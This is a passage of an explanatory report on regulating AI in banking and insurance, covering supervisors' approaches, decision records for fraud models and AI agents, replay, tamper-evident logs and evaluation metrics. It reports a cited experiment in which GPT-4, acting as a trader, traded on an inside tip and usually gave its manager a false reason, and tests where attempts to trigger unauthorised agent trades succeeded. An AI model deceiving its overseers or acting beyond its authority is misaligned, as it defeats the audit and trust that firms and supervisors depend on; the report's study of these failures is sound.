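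A bank in Britain also has to combine advice from several authorities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material on AI in finance within 18 months, each with its own mandate, legal tools and audience. A single automated loan refusal can concern the PRA because of the credit risk, the FCA because of the customer, and the data protection regulator because no person made the decision.

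### Canada puts all AI on the list

Friesen (2026) reports in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers must be able to prove how their AI makes decisions by May 1, 2027, when OSFI's guideline E-23 takes effect. OSFI expects each firm to keep a list of its models, rate the risk of each one, and validate and monitor the riskier ones more closely. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative AI.

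This is almost the opposite of the American choice. A Canadian bank would probably have to list a refund agent, rate it and decide how to monitor it, while the same agent at the bank's American subsidiary would fall outside the US model guidance. Many international banks will probably keep one list that meets the stricter standard, because two lists cost more and staff may put an agent on the wrong one. If so, Canada's guideline will also affect how some banks document their agents in the United States.

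### The AI Act covers credit scores but not fraud checks

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness or prices life or health insurance. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make sure the system keeps logs, and monitor how it performs after release. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Before first use, a lender must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A refused applicant can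 ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision.

A bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties. Some of these overlap with existing banking law, so the Act treats a bank that follows the EU's rules on internal governance as having met parts of the duties on quality management and monitoring. National financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act at banks. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

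The Act aims to protect people's rights, and a refused mortgage usually affects someone's life more than a late payment, though not necessarily more than frozen accounts. The exclusion of fraud detection would look odd if harm were judged mainly by speed and volume, because a model that decides on a million payments a day would then deserve more attention than one that scores a few hundred applicants.

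The ECB supervises the largest euro-area banks under existing banking law, so it can ask about their use of AI without relying on the AI Act. In July 2025 it added machine learning to its guide on the models that banks use to calculate capital, and it has included banks' use of AI in its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028. A large bank could therefore face detailed questions from the ECB about a fraud model that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk.

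### Singapore and Australia

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, including agents. A firm would list its uses of AI and assess each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. It would then choose suitable controls, such as testing before release, monitoring and managing changes. MAS does not fine firms for departing from guidelines, but it takes compliance into account when it assesses a firm's risk.

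Australia's CPS 230 is legally binding, though it isn't about AI. It requires a bank to identify its critical operations, which normally include payments, to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, and to test its controls. The bank must tell the regulator, APRA, within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident likely to have a material effect on its finances or critical operations. This applies whether the cause was a learned model, leftover code or a flood. Internal auditors must also review any proposed material arrangement to outsource a critical operation. If a bank wants a vendor to run its fraud model, its auditors may therefore have to review the arrangement first.

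An approach this general can miss harms that do not interrupt a service, such as a lender's unfair treatment of women. Australia's conduct regulator, ASIC, reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 firms in 2024 and found that nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered fairness or bias.

### Flexible principles or detailed rules?

Supporters of flexible principles argue that no supervisor can write one good test for every model. The OCC points out that a practice effective at one bank may not work at another with different risks, or for a model with a different purpose. A detailed rule can also require the wrong measure. Suppose a supervisor had required every bank to keep its population stability index, the usual measure of drift in credit scoring, below 0.25. The faulty fraud model would have passed easily, and its managers could have cited the rule in their defence.

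Detailed rules also go out of date. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, and even a critic of its removal accepts, in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful projects. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Mills Review called Britain's broad principles a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system" but expected mismatches as AI became more autonomous.

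Firms do not all want the same guidance from supervisors. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that the trade body's members want clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some would welcome non-binding worked examples. Others want further clarification only where there is evidence of a problem, presumably because examples tend to become requirements.

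The American Banker critic thinks the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit generative AI, but sees a risk in not replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests its agents, and the bank will have had to guess what a good answer looks like. The critic adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though regulators had called it guidance. That finding is only weak evidence that SR 11-7 was binding, because it was made under the Congressional Review Act, which defines a rule broadly enough to include many documents that bind nobody. But many banks did treat SR 11-7 as compulsory, and they may treat its replacement the same way.

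British firms have a similar complaint. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argues that the FCA's October findings do little to clarify what it expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervisory and enforcement action after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. Lawyers earn money from worried clients, so they have some reason to stress both the uncertainty and the risk of enforcement. Still, if both reports are right, a firm could face action over a standard it could not have read in advance.

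Uncertainty about how much evidence is enough probably costs small firms more than large ones. A large bank can afford to prepare too much. A small lender might spend as many hours documenting the same model, with far fewer loans to cover the cost, or decide not to use the model at all. The Mills Review raised the concern that the fixed costs of investing in AI would favour large incumbents, and preparing evidence adds to those costs.

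Supervisors could meet much of the critics' objection by prescribing what firms must measure and letting firms choose their methods. The EU's trading rules partly do this, since they require alerts within five seconds but let each firm choose the size of its limits. A banking supervisor could require every bank to report how long it takes to stop each important model, as measured in a drill. Firms would know what to prepare, supervisors could compare them, and the rule would not become obsolete when the technology changed. It would work less well for wrong refusals of credit, where the hard part is noticing the fault.

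### Can supervisors test what they are shown?

A bank examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), with much of that time spent requesting information, discussing what it means and redrafting reports. Twelve people working 35 hours a week for 12 weeks have 5,040 hours. If they spent all of those hours checking the invented bank's payments at five minutes each, they would check about 60,000, or less than an hour and a half's worth.

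Examiners could instead check a random sample of 3,000 payments, which is enough to detect the invented fault almost every time and would take 5% of the team's time. They should draw the sample themselves, because a bank could choose to show them only the good payments. They also need staff who can recognise a wrong decision. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision division's staff by about 30% by the end of 2026, which will make such people harder to spare.

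The FCA's AI Live Testing programme works with firms before their AI reaches many customers. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reports that firms ready to use AI in live markets get help from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. Hiring a specialist is a reasonable way for a regulator to get skills it lacks. But the programme is small. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, and possibly more. Firms also volunteer, so the programme is unlikely to reach those with the most to hide.

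Access is a bigger problem when the model belongs to a vendor. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the argument of techUK, a technology trade body, that sovereignty over AI rests on control and choice. A bank may well have the control to switch the model off and the choice to buy another, but still be unable to show an examiner how the model reached a decision.

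Some supervisors can oversee technology vendors directly. US banking agencies may examine companies that provide certain services to banks, and in November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical, which puts them under direct oversight. Britain created a similar power, but in January 2026, a year after it took effect, the Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet used it on any supplier. These powers mainly concern whether a service is secure and stays available, so they may not help an examiner find out why a loan was refused.

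Supervisors who examine one bank at a time can also miss a fault that several banks share. HSF Kramer reports that the Mills Review considered shared dependence on AI the most important change for the FCA to monitor, because the resulting risks fall outside the supervision of individual firms. Suppose ten banks use the same vendor's fraud model and an update costs each of them £1.5 million a day. Each bank's supervisor might regard the loss as minor, although the combined loss is £15 million a day. A supervisor could look for such faults by having all ten banks run the same 500 test payments after each update and send in the results.

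Supervisors are also turning to AI. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to automate more of its work, analyse what firms are doing and intervene sooner. Software could compare 500 test results from each of ten banks in seconds, or read thousands of incident reports that no examiner has time to read. But like an auditor's automated tests, it can't make up for missing data.

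Examiners can ask the bank to run a timed drill while they watch, which is one of the most useful checks they can make. The drill takes an afternoon and requires no special tools or understanding of how the model works.

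## What must be recorded so that one decision can be reconstructed?

A supervisor doesn't need to understand a bank's fraud model to time how quickly the bank stops it, but explaining one of the model's decisions is harder. Suppose a customer of the invented bank complains in September that it held her £2,400 payment for two days in March, and that she lost the flat she was trying to rent. By then the bank has retrained the model six times and the employee who reviewed the payment has left, so the bank can answer her only from its records.

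A decision record is the stored facts used to reconstruct one decision. It is good enough if someone who took no part in the decision can establish from it alone what information the system had, which version ran, what it did, who or what authorised the action, and what followed.

### The record of one held payment

All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider can check |
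|---|---|---|
| Number | 2026-03-10, payment 584,713 | Whether any decision is missing from the sequence |
| Times | Request at 14:02:07.118, decision at 14:02:07.164 | What happened first |
| Payment | £2,400 from customer C-4471 to payee P-9023 | Whether this is the payment in the complaint |
| Inputs | First payment to this payee; customer's largest payment in the past year was £310; fraud report R-207 names the payee's account | What information the model had |
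| Sources | Customer history read at 14:02:07.121; fraud report received from another bank on March 9 | Whether the data was current, and who supplied it |
| Missing inputs | Phone location unavailable, so the system used "unknown" | Whether a default value affected the result |
| Version | Model 14.2, input code 8.0, threshold 0.80, with the fingerprint of each file | Whether the approved version ran |
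| Output | Fraud probability 0.91, payment held | Whether the action followed from the score |
| Authority | Rule 12, which lets the model hold any payment; committee approval of February 12 | Whether the model had permission |
| Human action | Reviewer 31 phoned the customer at 15:10, kept the hold and asked the other bank to confirm its report | Whether a person really reviewed the case |
| Notices | Texts to the customer at 14:03 and 15:25, with their wording | What the bank told her |
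| Outcome | March 12: the other bank withdrew its report; reviewer 31 released the payment at 10:15 | Whether the decision was right |

The model worked as designed, but one of its inputs was wrong because the other bank had mistyped an account number in its fraud report. The invented bank could not have discovered this by looking up the payee again in September, because the database would by then have contained no fraud report and the hold would have looked baseless. The record must therefore contain the inputs as they were at 14:02 on March 10, or a reference to a database that keeps every past value.

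The report's number is useful too, because the bank can search for every other payment that the model held on the strength of R-207.

The faulty update wrongly releases 5,000 payments a day. The bank needs the inputs and versions behind all released payments to work out which ones it should have held. It would not have them if, because customers complain about held payments, it kept full records only for the 10,000 a day that the model holds.

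### What an AI agent adds

The record of an agent's decision needs all of these fields, plus each step between the request and the action. Suppose the bank's refund agent pays a fraud victim £1,400. Before paying, it retrieves the refund policy, the customer's emails and a note about the customer that it saved in May. It then checks the account through the payment system and has a second agent check whether the claim matches a known scam. An employee also has to approve the refund because it exceeds £1,000.

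The bank should store the policy's wording as the agent retrieved it, because the policy may change later. It should also record when the agent wrote the note and what information the agent used. It needs the tool's name, the inputs and the result for each tool call, and both messages from the exchange between agents. The record of the approval should include what the employee saw on the screen, because a click proves little if the screen showed only "Refund £1,400?".

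Stored memory is the hardest part to trace, because an error can enter it long before causing any harm. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional trade in their November 2026 survey of trading agents built on language models. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. If the records link the belief to the headline and both orders to the belief, the reviewer can trace the loss back to the headline and then identify every order the headline affected. The reviewer can exclude a bond trade on day 4 because it has no such link.

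When several agents work together, the reviewer also has to work out which one made the mistake. In one set of tests that the survey cites, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### What the trading-agent survey found

Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as an auditor would. The table applies their ranking to the refund agent, from weakest to strongest.

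| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its statement that the customer was a victim of fraud |
| Internal records | The bank's log of the agent's tool calls |
| Re-performance and stress tests | The same claim run again, with and without the saved note |
| Model inspection | Measurements inside the model of what influenced its output |
| External confirmation | The receiving bank's confirmation that £1,400 arrived |

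The ranking depends mainly on how independent the evidence is of the agent, but the best evidence also depends on the question being asked. The receiving bank can confirm that the money arrived, but not why the agent sent it. In the fictional Nvidia trade, the broker's statement lists 2,800 shares and the agent's books list 3,000. The difference shows that part of the second order never went through, but not that the headline was false.

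The survey also identifies ten signals, or kinds of record, that a reviewer might need. They are listed here from the most to the least common in the studies it covers:

1. The agent's reasoning and stated confidence
2. Inputs with the time of each
3. The model's version and settings
4. Messages between agents
5. Results over time
6. Changes to memory and positions
7. The link from each order to its purpose and authorisation
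8. Human approvals and overrides
9. Records from outside, such as a broker's
10. Replays on identical inputs

Five of these are essential for reconstructing a decision: inputs, reasoning, version, the link from order to purpose, and human intervention. Four studies in the survey recorded three of the five and none recorded more, so this research doesn't give banks a tested template for a complete record. The counts are provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. Most of the studies describe research systems whose designers had no auditor to satisfy, so real trading firms may keep better records.

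Authority-Inference Separation, one of the four closest designs, is a good model for recording authorisation. Its agent can only propose a trade. Conventional software then checks the agent's identity, its limits and any approvals, and issues a single-use token for that exact trade. In tests, all 36 attempts to cause an unauthorised action succeeded against an agent that could trade directly, and 20 of 36 succeeded against one whose prompt contained the rules. None of the 36 succeeded against the separated design, which still allowed all eight legitimate trades. An auditor can use the token to trace each trade to its authorisation, but not to the reasoning behind it.

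### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

The record of a decision needs more than the agent's own explanation, however fluent. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that are likely to come next, so the explanation may not match the calculation that led to the decision.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models describe the effect of each input on their predictions. Four small open models predicted company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. The researchers asked each model whether each input, such as a company's debt, would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, then measured the actual effect with SHAP, a standard method that replaces an input with typical values and records how the prediction changes.

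The models' answers matched the measured effects for 25% to 57% of inputs on average, depending on the model and the wording of the question, compared with 33% for random guessing. Asking the models to explain their answers helped only a little. A lender could not have used these answers to explain a refusal, although larger models may do better, and the questions were about inputs in general rather than one particular decision.

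An agent may also hide its reasons. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, acted as a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a different reason. An auditor who read only the agent's report would usually have seen a false reason for the trade.

People also give tidy reasons afterwards, so auditors ask for the loan file rather than the loan officer's recollection. An agent's stated reasons are useful because an auditor can test them. Suppose the refund agent refuses a request and gives the account's age as the reason. The auditor can rerun the request 20 times with an older account. If the agent refuses every time, the account's age probably did not decide the outcome, although it may have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient.

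### Running the decision again

Replay means running a past decision again on the same inputs to see whether the result is the same. To replay the March payment, an auditor loads version 14.2 of the fraud model and enters the stored inputs. The result should again be 0.91. A result of 0.62 would mean the stored inputs, model or code differ from those used that day.

A replay of an agent's decision has to use stored copies of the agent's memory and of every tool result. If the agent called the real tools during the replay, it would get today's account balance and might pay a refund a second time.

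Even then, the replay can give a different answer. Language models normally generate words partly at random, and some vendors no longer let customers switch this off. Rounding can also cause differences, because a busy processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A difference that small can change which of two almost equally likely words the model generates, and all the text after that word may then change. The vendor may also have withdrawn the version that made the decision.

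*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how often agents reach the same decision when they handle the same case again. Each agent handled up to 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and up to 50 invented errors in financial data, normally three to eight times each. A case counted as repeatable only if every run ended in the same decision.

| Model | Repeatable alerts | Repeatable data errors | Alerts matching the expected answer |
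|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 68% | 94% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 68% | No result | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 82% | 84% | 33% |
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 72% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 86% | 84% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 100% | 94% | 38% |

The paper calls the Opus model Opus 4.5, but Khatchadourian's later work calls it Opus 4. Ren and colleagues give a range of 50% to 96% for the four Google and Anthropic models, which the paper classes as frontier models. Both figures come from a third task, on investment portfolios, which Khatchadourian has since excluded because its test data was inconsistent. Without that task, the range is 64% to 94%.

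The small Qwen model was the most repeatable, partly because it returned "investigate" for 76% of the alerts. A bank that selected agents for repeatability alone might choose one that makes the same mistake every time. However, the expected answers were Khatchadourian's own, and no independent expert had checked them.

Newer models repeat their decisions fairly consistently but often reach them by different routes. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs ended in the most common decision for their case. (This measure gives partial credit when the runs disagree, so 95% means that all three agreed in at least about 85% of cases.) But only 45% to 52% of the runs followed the most common path for their case, with the same tools in the same order and the same inputs and results.

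Some of these differences were harmless, such as a reworded note to a colleague, but others changed the evidence the agent found. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes to a data error. Its search term in one run returned nothing, but a slightly different term in the other two runs returned a record of 50 similar cases. The agent referred the error to a person in all three runs, so an auditor who compared only the decisions would not have noticed that one run lacked the relevant history.

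A mismatch therefore means different things for different systems. The fraud model should reproduce its score exactly, so one mismatch needs an explanation. For an agent, the auditor should replay the decision perhaps 20 times and report how many runs match. If the agent normally repeats such decisions 90% of the time, one or two mismatches are expected. If none of the 20 match, the record is probably wrong or incomplete.

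A bank can also make its agents easier to replay by giving them less choice. In the same study, two small models each ran 50 cases eight times, following a fixed sequence of four tools. Within each of the 99 groups of repeated runs with complete records, the decision and the path were identical.

### Logs that look complete

Logs of repeated runs can also agree with one another and still be incomplete. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs by two small models, in which every case had repeated perfectly, and deleted the first tool call from each log. The logs still agreed perfectly because they were all missing the same step. They also agreed after Khatchadourian deleted every call.

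A check for required tools flagged only the 24 runs in which the task needed them. Comparing the logs with a separate record of completed tool calls flagged all 48 runs. The invented bank could do the same through ordinary reconciliation, matching the refund agent's log against the payment system's log every night. This works because the agent does not write both logs.

Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested whether the presence of a log is a good sign that it contains enough information. The benchmark asks whether a record establishes eight things:

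- who acted
- on whose authority
- what action they took, and within what limits
- which policy applied
- what evidence supported the decision
- which data or accounts the action touched
- which versions were running
- how well an outsider can verify all this

Solozobov built 64 artificial cases from eight kinds of record. Eight cases were complete. The other 56 either lacked something, such as the policy or the chain of approval, or contained conflicting identities. A simple check that passed any case with a log of the agent's steps wrongly passed 48 of the 64 cases (75%). A check for a signed or chained ledger wrongly passed 32 (50%).

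These percentages depend heavily on the design, since a check that passed everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases. They do not show how often real records are inadequate. Stricter checklists passed only the eight complete cases. Solozobov's own scoring program did the same, although it judged only 56% of the individual properties correctly. The lesson for a bank is to test what is in the record. Once a week, an auditor could give a colleague the record of one random decision and ask them to explain the decision from that record alone.

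### Preventing changes to the record

The bank also has to show that nobody altered the record after the complaint arrived. One way is write-once storage, which lets software add a record but prevents anyone from changing or deleting it before a set date.

Another is a hash chain, which makes changes visible. "Hash" is the technical name for a file's fingerprint, and in a hash chain each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. Here is a toy version, in which the fingerprint is the last three digits of 7 × the previous fingerprint + the amount:

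| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,400 | 7 × 0 + 2,400 = 2,400 | 400 |
| 2 | £85 | 7 × 400 + 85 = 2,885 | 885 |
| 3 | £910 | 7 × 885 + 910 = 7,105 | 105 |

If someone changes the second amount to £95, its fingerprint becomes 895 and the third becomes 175. An auditor who wrote down 105 the night before can tell that something has changed. Some changes are easy to hide in this toy version, because changing £85 to £1,085 leaves every fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

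An insider who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The bank should therefore send the latest fingerprint each night to someone outside the team, such as internal audit. The bank can then use that one short string to detect later changes to any of the day's million entries. Neither the fingerprints nor the outside copy helps if an entry was false when the system wrote it, or if the system never wrote it.

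### What the law requires firms to keep

| Rule | Records | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US) | Brokers' business records | Three or six years for most |
| Regulation B (US) | Consumer credit applications | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
| RTS 6 (EU) | Orders by high-frequency trading firms | Five years |
| AI Act, Article 19 (EU) | Automatic logs of high-risk AI, such as credit scoring | Six months |

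Rule 17a-4 used to require write-once storage for brokers' electronic records. Since January 2023, brokers have been able to keep an audit trail instead, from which they can recreate any record that someone changes or deletes.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 sets how long the provider must keep the logs. Financial firms keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Article 12 gives the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but does not list the fields that a credit-scoring log needs, so a lender could keep logs for years and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

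Six months is also a short time to keep records of credit decisions. Even in the worst case, a borrower may take four months to default, and customers in Britain can generally take a complaint to the financial ombudsman up to six years after the event. A bank would be wise to keep the records of a decision for as long as the customer can complain about it.

Ren and colleagues point out that neither Rule 17a-4 nor the AI Act settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning. A firm that deletes them after a month because no rule clearly mentions them may have a record of the trade but no way to explain it.

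### How supervisors already reconstruct trading

After US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on May 6, 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to combine records from many separate markets. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). This database records orders for US shares and options from the first instruction, through any changes, to a trade or cancellation, so an investigator can follow one order across several brokers and exchanges.

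EU trading records go further because firms' transaction reports identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. A bank could do the same for payments by giving every model and agent its own identifier.

Records from different firms are hard to combine if the firms' clocks differ. The CAT's rules generally allow brokers' clocks to be up to 50 milliseconds off official time, so two brokers' clocks may differ by as much as 100 milliseconds. At Knight Capital's rate of 1,500 trades a second, about 150 trades could happen in that time. The EU requires high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, but races between the fastest firms often last only 5 to 10 microseconds. To find out who won such a race, an investigator needs the exchange's own sequence of messages.

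On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, Newsroom America reported. The SEC would take over the CAT database from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it instead of the industry, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, supports the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Comments are due by January 25, 2027, and the existing system remains in place for now.

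The proposal is mainly about who runs and pays for the database, so it would not fill the largest gap in the records for AI agents. The CAT can show when an agent sent an order, but not what the agent had read beforehand.

### Reasons owed to customers

Regulation B gives an applicant who is refused a loan in the United States the right to know the specific main reasons. The lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

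Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant scores 560. A typical successful applicant scores 640. Compared with that person, the applicant lost 45 points for high debts, 25 for a missed payment and 10 for a short credit history. The lender would probably give the first two as its main reasons for refusing.

With a simple points system, anyone can check this subtraction. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input may depend on the others, and the order of the reasons can change with the method and the comparison group. The lender should therefore store the method and the comparison group with the decision. If it waits until the applicant complains and then works out the reasons with the current model, it may give reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal.

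A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's automated check indicated poor creditworthiness. In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example by saying that the customer would have passed with €200 more monthly income.

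To give that kind of answer months later, a firm needs the original inputs and a working copy of the model version that made the decision. A bank that has deleted that version can't test whether €200 would have changed the decision.

British law generally requires a bank that delays a payment to tell the customer why. But a bank that suspects money laundering may be forbidden to reveal its suspicion. The bank should therefore record its full reasons separately from what it told the customer, and restrict who can read that record.

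### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

The fraud model's records are cheap to store. If each record takes 5 kilobytes, a million payments a day produce 5 gigabytes, which adds up to about 11 terabytes over six years. At a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte a month, storing 11 terabytes costs about $2,600 a year. An agent's records take far more space. If one refund takes 40 steps and the record of each step, including all the text the agent read, takes 100 kilobytes, then 2,000 refunds a day produce 8 gigabytes, more than the fraud model produces for a million payments.

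Privacy is a harder problem, because payments can reveal a person's illness, religion or debts. EU and British law require firms to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than necessary. A firm could be fined for keeping too much, or be unable to defend a decision because it kept too little. The SEC faced a similar choice with the CAT database, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

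Deleting one customer's data would also break a hash chain. A bank can avoid this by encrypting each customer's details with a separate key and calculating the fingerprints from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key, which makes the details unreadable, but the fingerprints still match. But if the bank loses a key too early, it can no longer read the evidence.

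Trade secrets are the last obstacle. Vendors don't want competitors to learn how their models work, and banks don't want criminals to learn which signs of fraud they look for. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court held that a firm cannot refuse an explanation just because it calls the information a trade secret. The firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The bank's contract with the vendor should therefore let the bank obtain the vendor's records when an authority asks for them.

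## What shows that a model behaves well across all its decisions?

A complete record can show that one decision was justified, but a bank also has to show that its model stays within its approved limits in live use, for every group of customers and in unusual conditions. Neither the pre-launch test report nor many decision records can show that.

The test report describes how the model performed on past cases. Since then, customers, criminals and the surrounding software may all have changed. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents warned that a model's behaviour can be very different from what validators approved, and that every AI model has weaknesses that tests miss. (The document collects 67 responses, only 15 of them from regulated firms, and does not give the FCA's own view.)

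Decision records come from live use, but an auditor may not see a pattern in them. If the invented fraud model holds one in ten payments from customers over 80, and fewer than one in 100 from everyone else, the auditor could read 60 of these holds and still find a plausible reason for every one.

### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
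| Accuracy against outcomes | How often the model was right, where the bank knows the outcome | Fraud is so rare that a useless model scores well |
| Cost of errors | Whether the expensive mistakes are under control | An average hides a few customers who suffer badly |
| Results by customer group | Whether some customers fare worse | Small groups give noisy figures, and a gap does not explain itself |
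| Rare, severe cases | How the model copes with the emergencies in the test | Nobody tests an emergency that nobody imagined |
| Limit breaches | Whether the automatic limits blocked what they should | A disconnected limit also shows no breaches |
| Overrides | Whether the model or its reviewers have changed | A perfect team and a careless one can have the same rate |
| Complaints | That particular customers believe they suffered harm | People who don't know about an error can't complain |
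| Incidents | Which faults the bank found, and how it responded | A bank that looks less finds fewer |
| Time to stop | How fast staff can halt a fault in a drill | The drill includes an alarm, and a real fault may not set one off |

Accuracy is nearly worthless for judging a fraud model, though it is the figure managers quote most readily. Suppose that on a normal day the model holds 10,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and releases another 200 fraudulent payments. Each released fraud costs £3,000, and each needless hold costs £4 for a reviewer's time and a short delay.

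| | Honest payments held | Frauds released | Accuracy | Daily cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud model | 9,000 | 200 | 99.08% | £636,000 |
| A model that releases everything | 0 | 1,200 | 99.88% | £3.6 million |

The useless model is more accurate, but its mistakes cost almost six times as much. Releasing everything would become cheaper only if a needless hold cost more than about £333 on average, far above the £4 used here. But £4 is an average of the bank's own costs and leaves out the customer who lost a flat because of a held payment, so the bank should list its worst individual cases next to the average.

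Days are a better unit than decisions for counting rare disasters, because one fault can cause thousands of errors. If the fraud model has made 300 million decisions over 300 days without a disaster, that counts as 300 successes. By the arithmetic for clean samples, this shows only that the chance of a disaster on any given day is below about 1%, which still allows for three or four a year. Testers can partly make up for the limited evidence by running the model on the busiest payday of the past five years, or with half of its data missing.

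Complaints are biased in a more predictable direction, because they understate problems among customers who seldom complain. In July 2026 the FCA found that some firms relied too heavily on complaints and did not use their other data to look for risks, according to *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow. For example, the fraud model might needlessly delay 1,800 payments a day from customers over 80 and 7,200 from everyone else. If 0.2% of the older customers complain and 1% of the others do, the bank receives about four complaints from older customers and 72 from the others, so older customers make about 5% of the complaints despite suffering 20% of the needless delays.

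### Outcomes that arrive late

A borrower may take a year to default, so a lender's newest loans look good. Suppose a growing lender has 10,000 year-old loans, 300 of which have defaulted, and 10,000 loans made last month, none of which has defaulted yet. Its overall default rate is 1.5%, but the rate among the year-old loans is 3%.

The lender can avoid this if it groups loans by the month it made them and compares each group with earlier groups at the same age. Suppose 0.6% of last year's borrowers had missed a payment after three months, and 3% defaulted within the year. If 0.9% of this year's borrowers have missed a payment after three months, about 4.5% might default. That estimate assumes the ratio of defaults to early missed payments stays the same, which may not be true if a new model approves a different kind of borrower.

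Model changes make the delay a bigger problem. A lender that retrains its model every month will have replaced it 12 times before it has a full year of outcomes, so those outcomes come from a version no longer in use. They are still useful if the lender can show that the current version decides nearly all the same cases the same way.

### Outcomes that never arrive

A refused loan is never repaid or defaulted on, so there is no outcome to show whether the refusal was right. Suppose a lending model wrongly refuses every self-employed applicant. If the people it approves repay well, its measured accuracy will be excellent despite the wrong refusals.

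Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, so a model's results on cases with known outcomes can give a biased picture of its results on all cases, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains. That paper is about cardiac arrest patients, whose doctors' decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether they would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' guesses for the rest. A bank could similarly ask experienced fraud analysts to judge whether payments it cancelled were fraudulent, though the analysts may make the same mistakes as the model.

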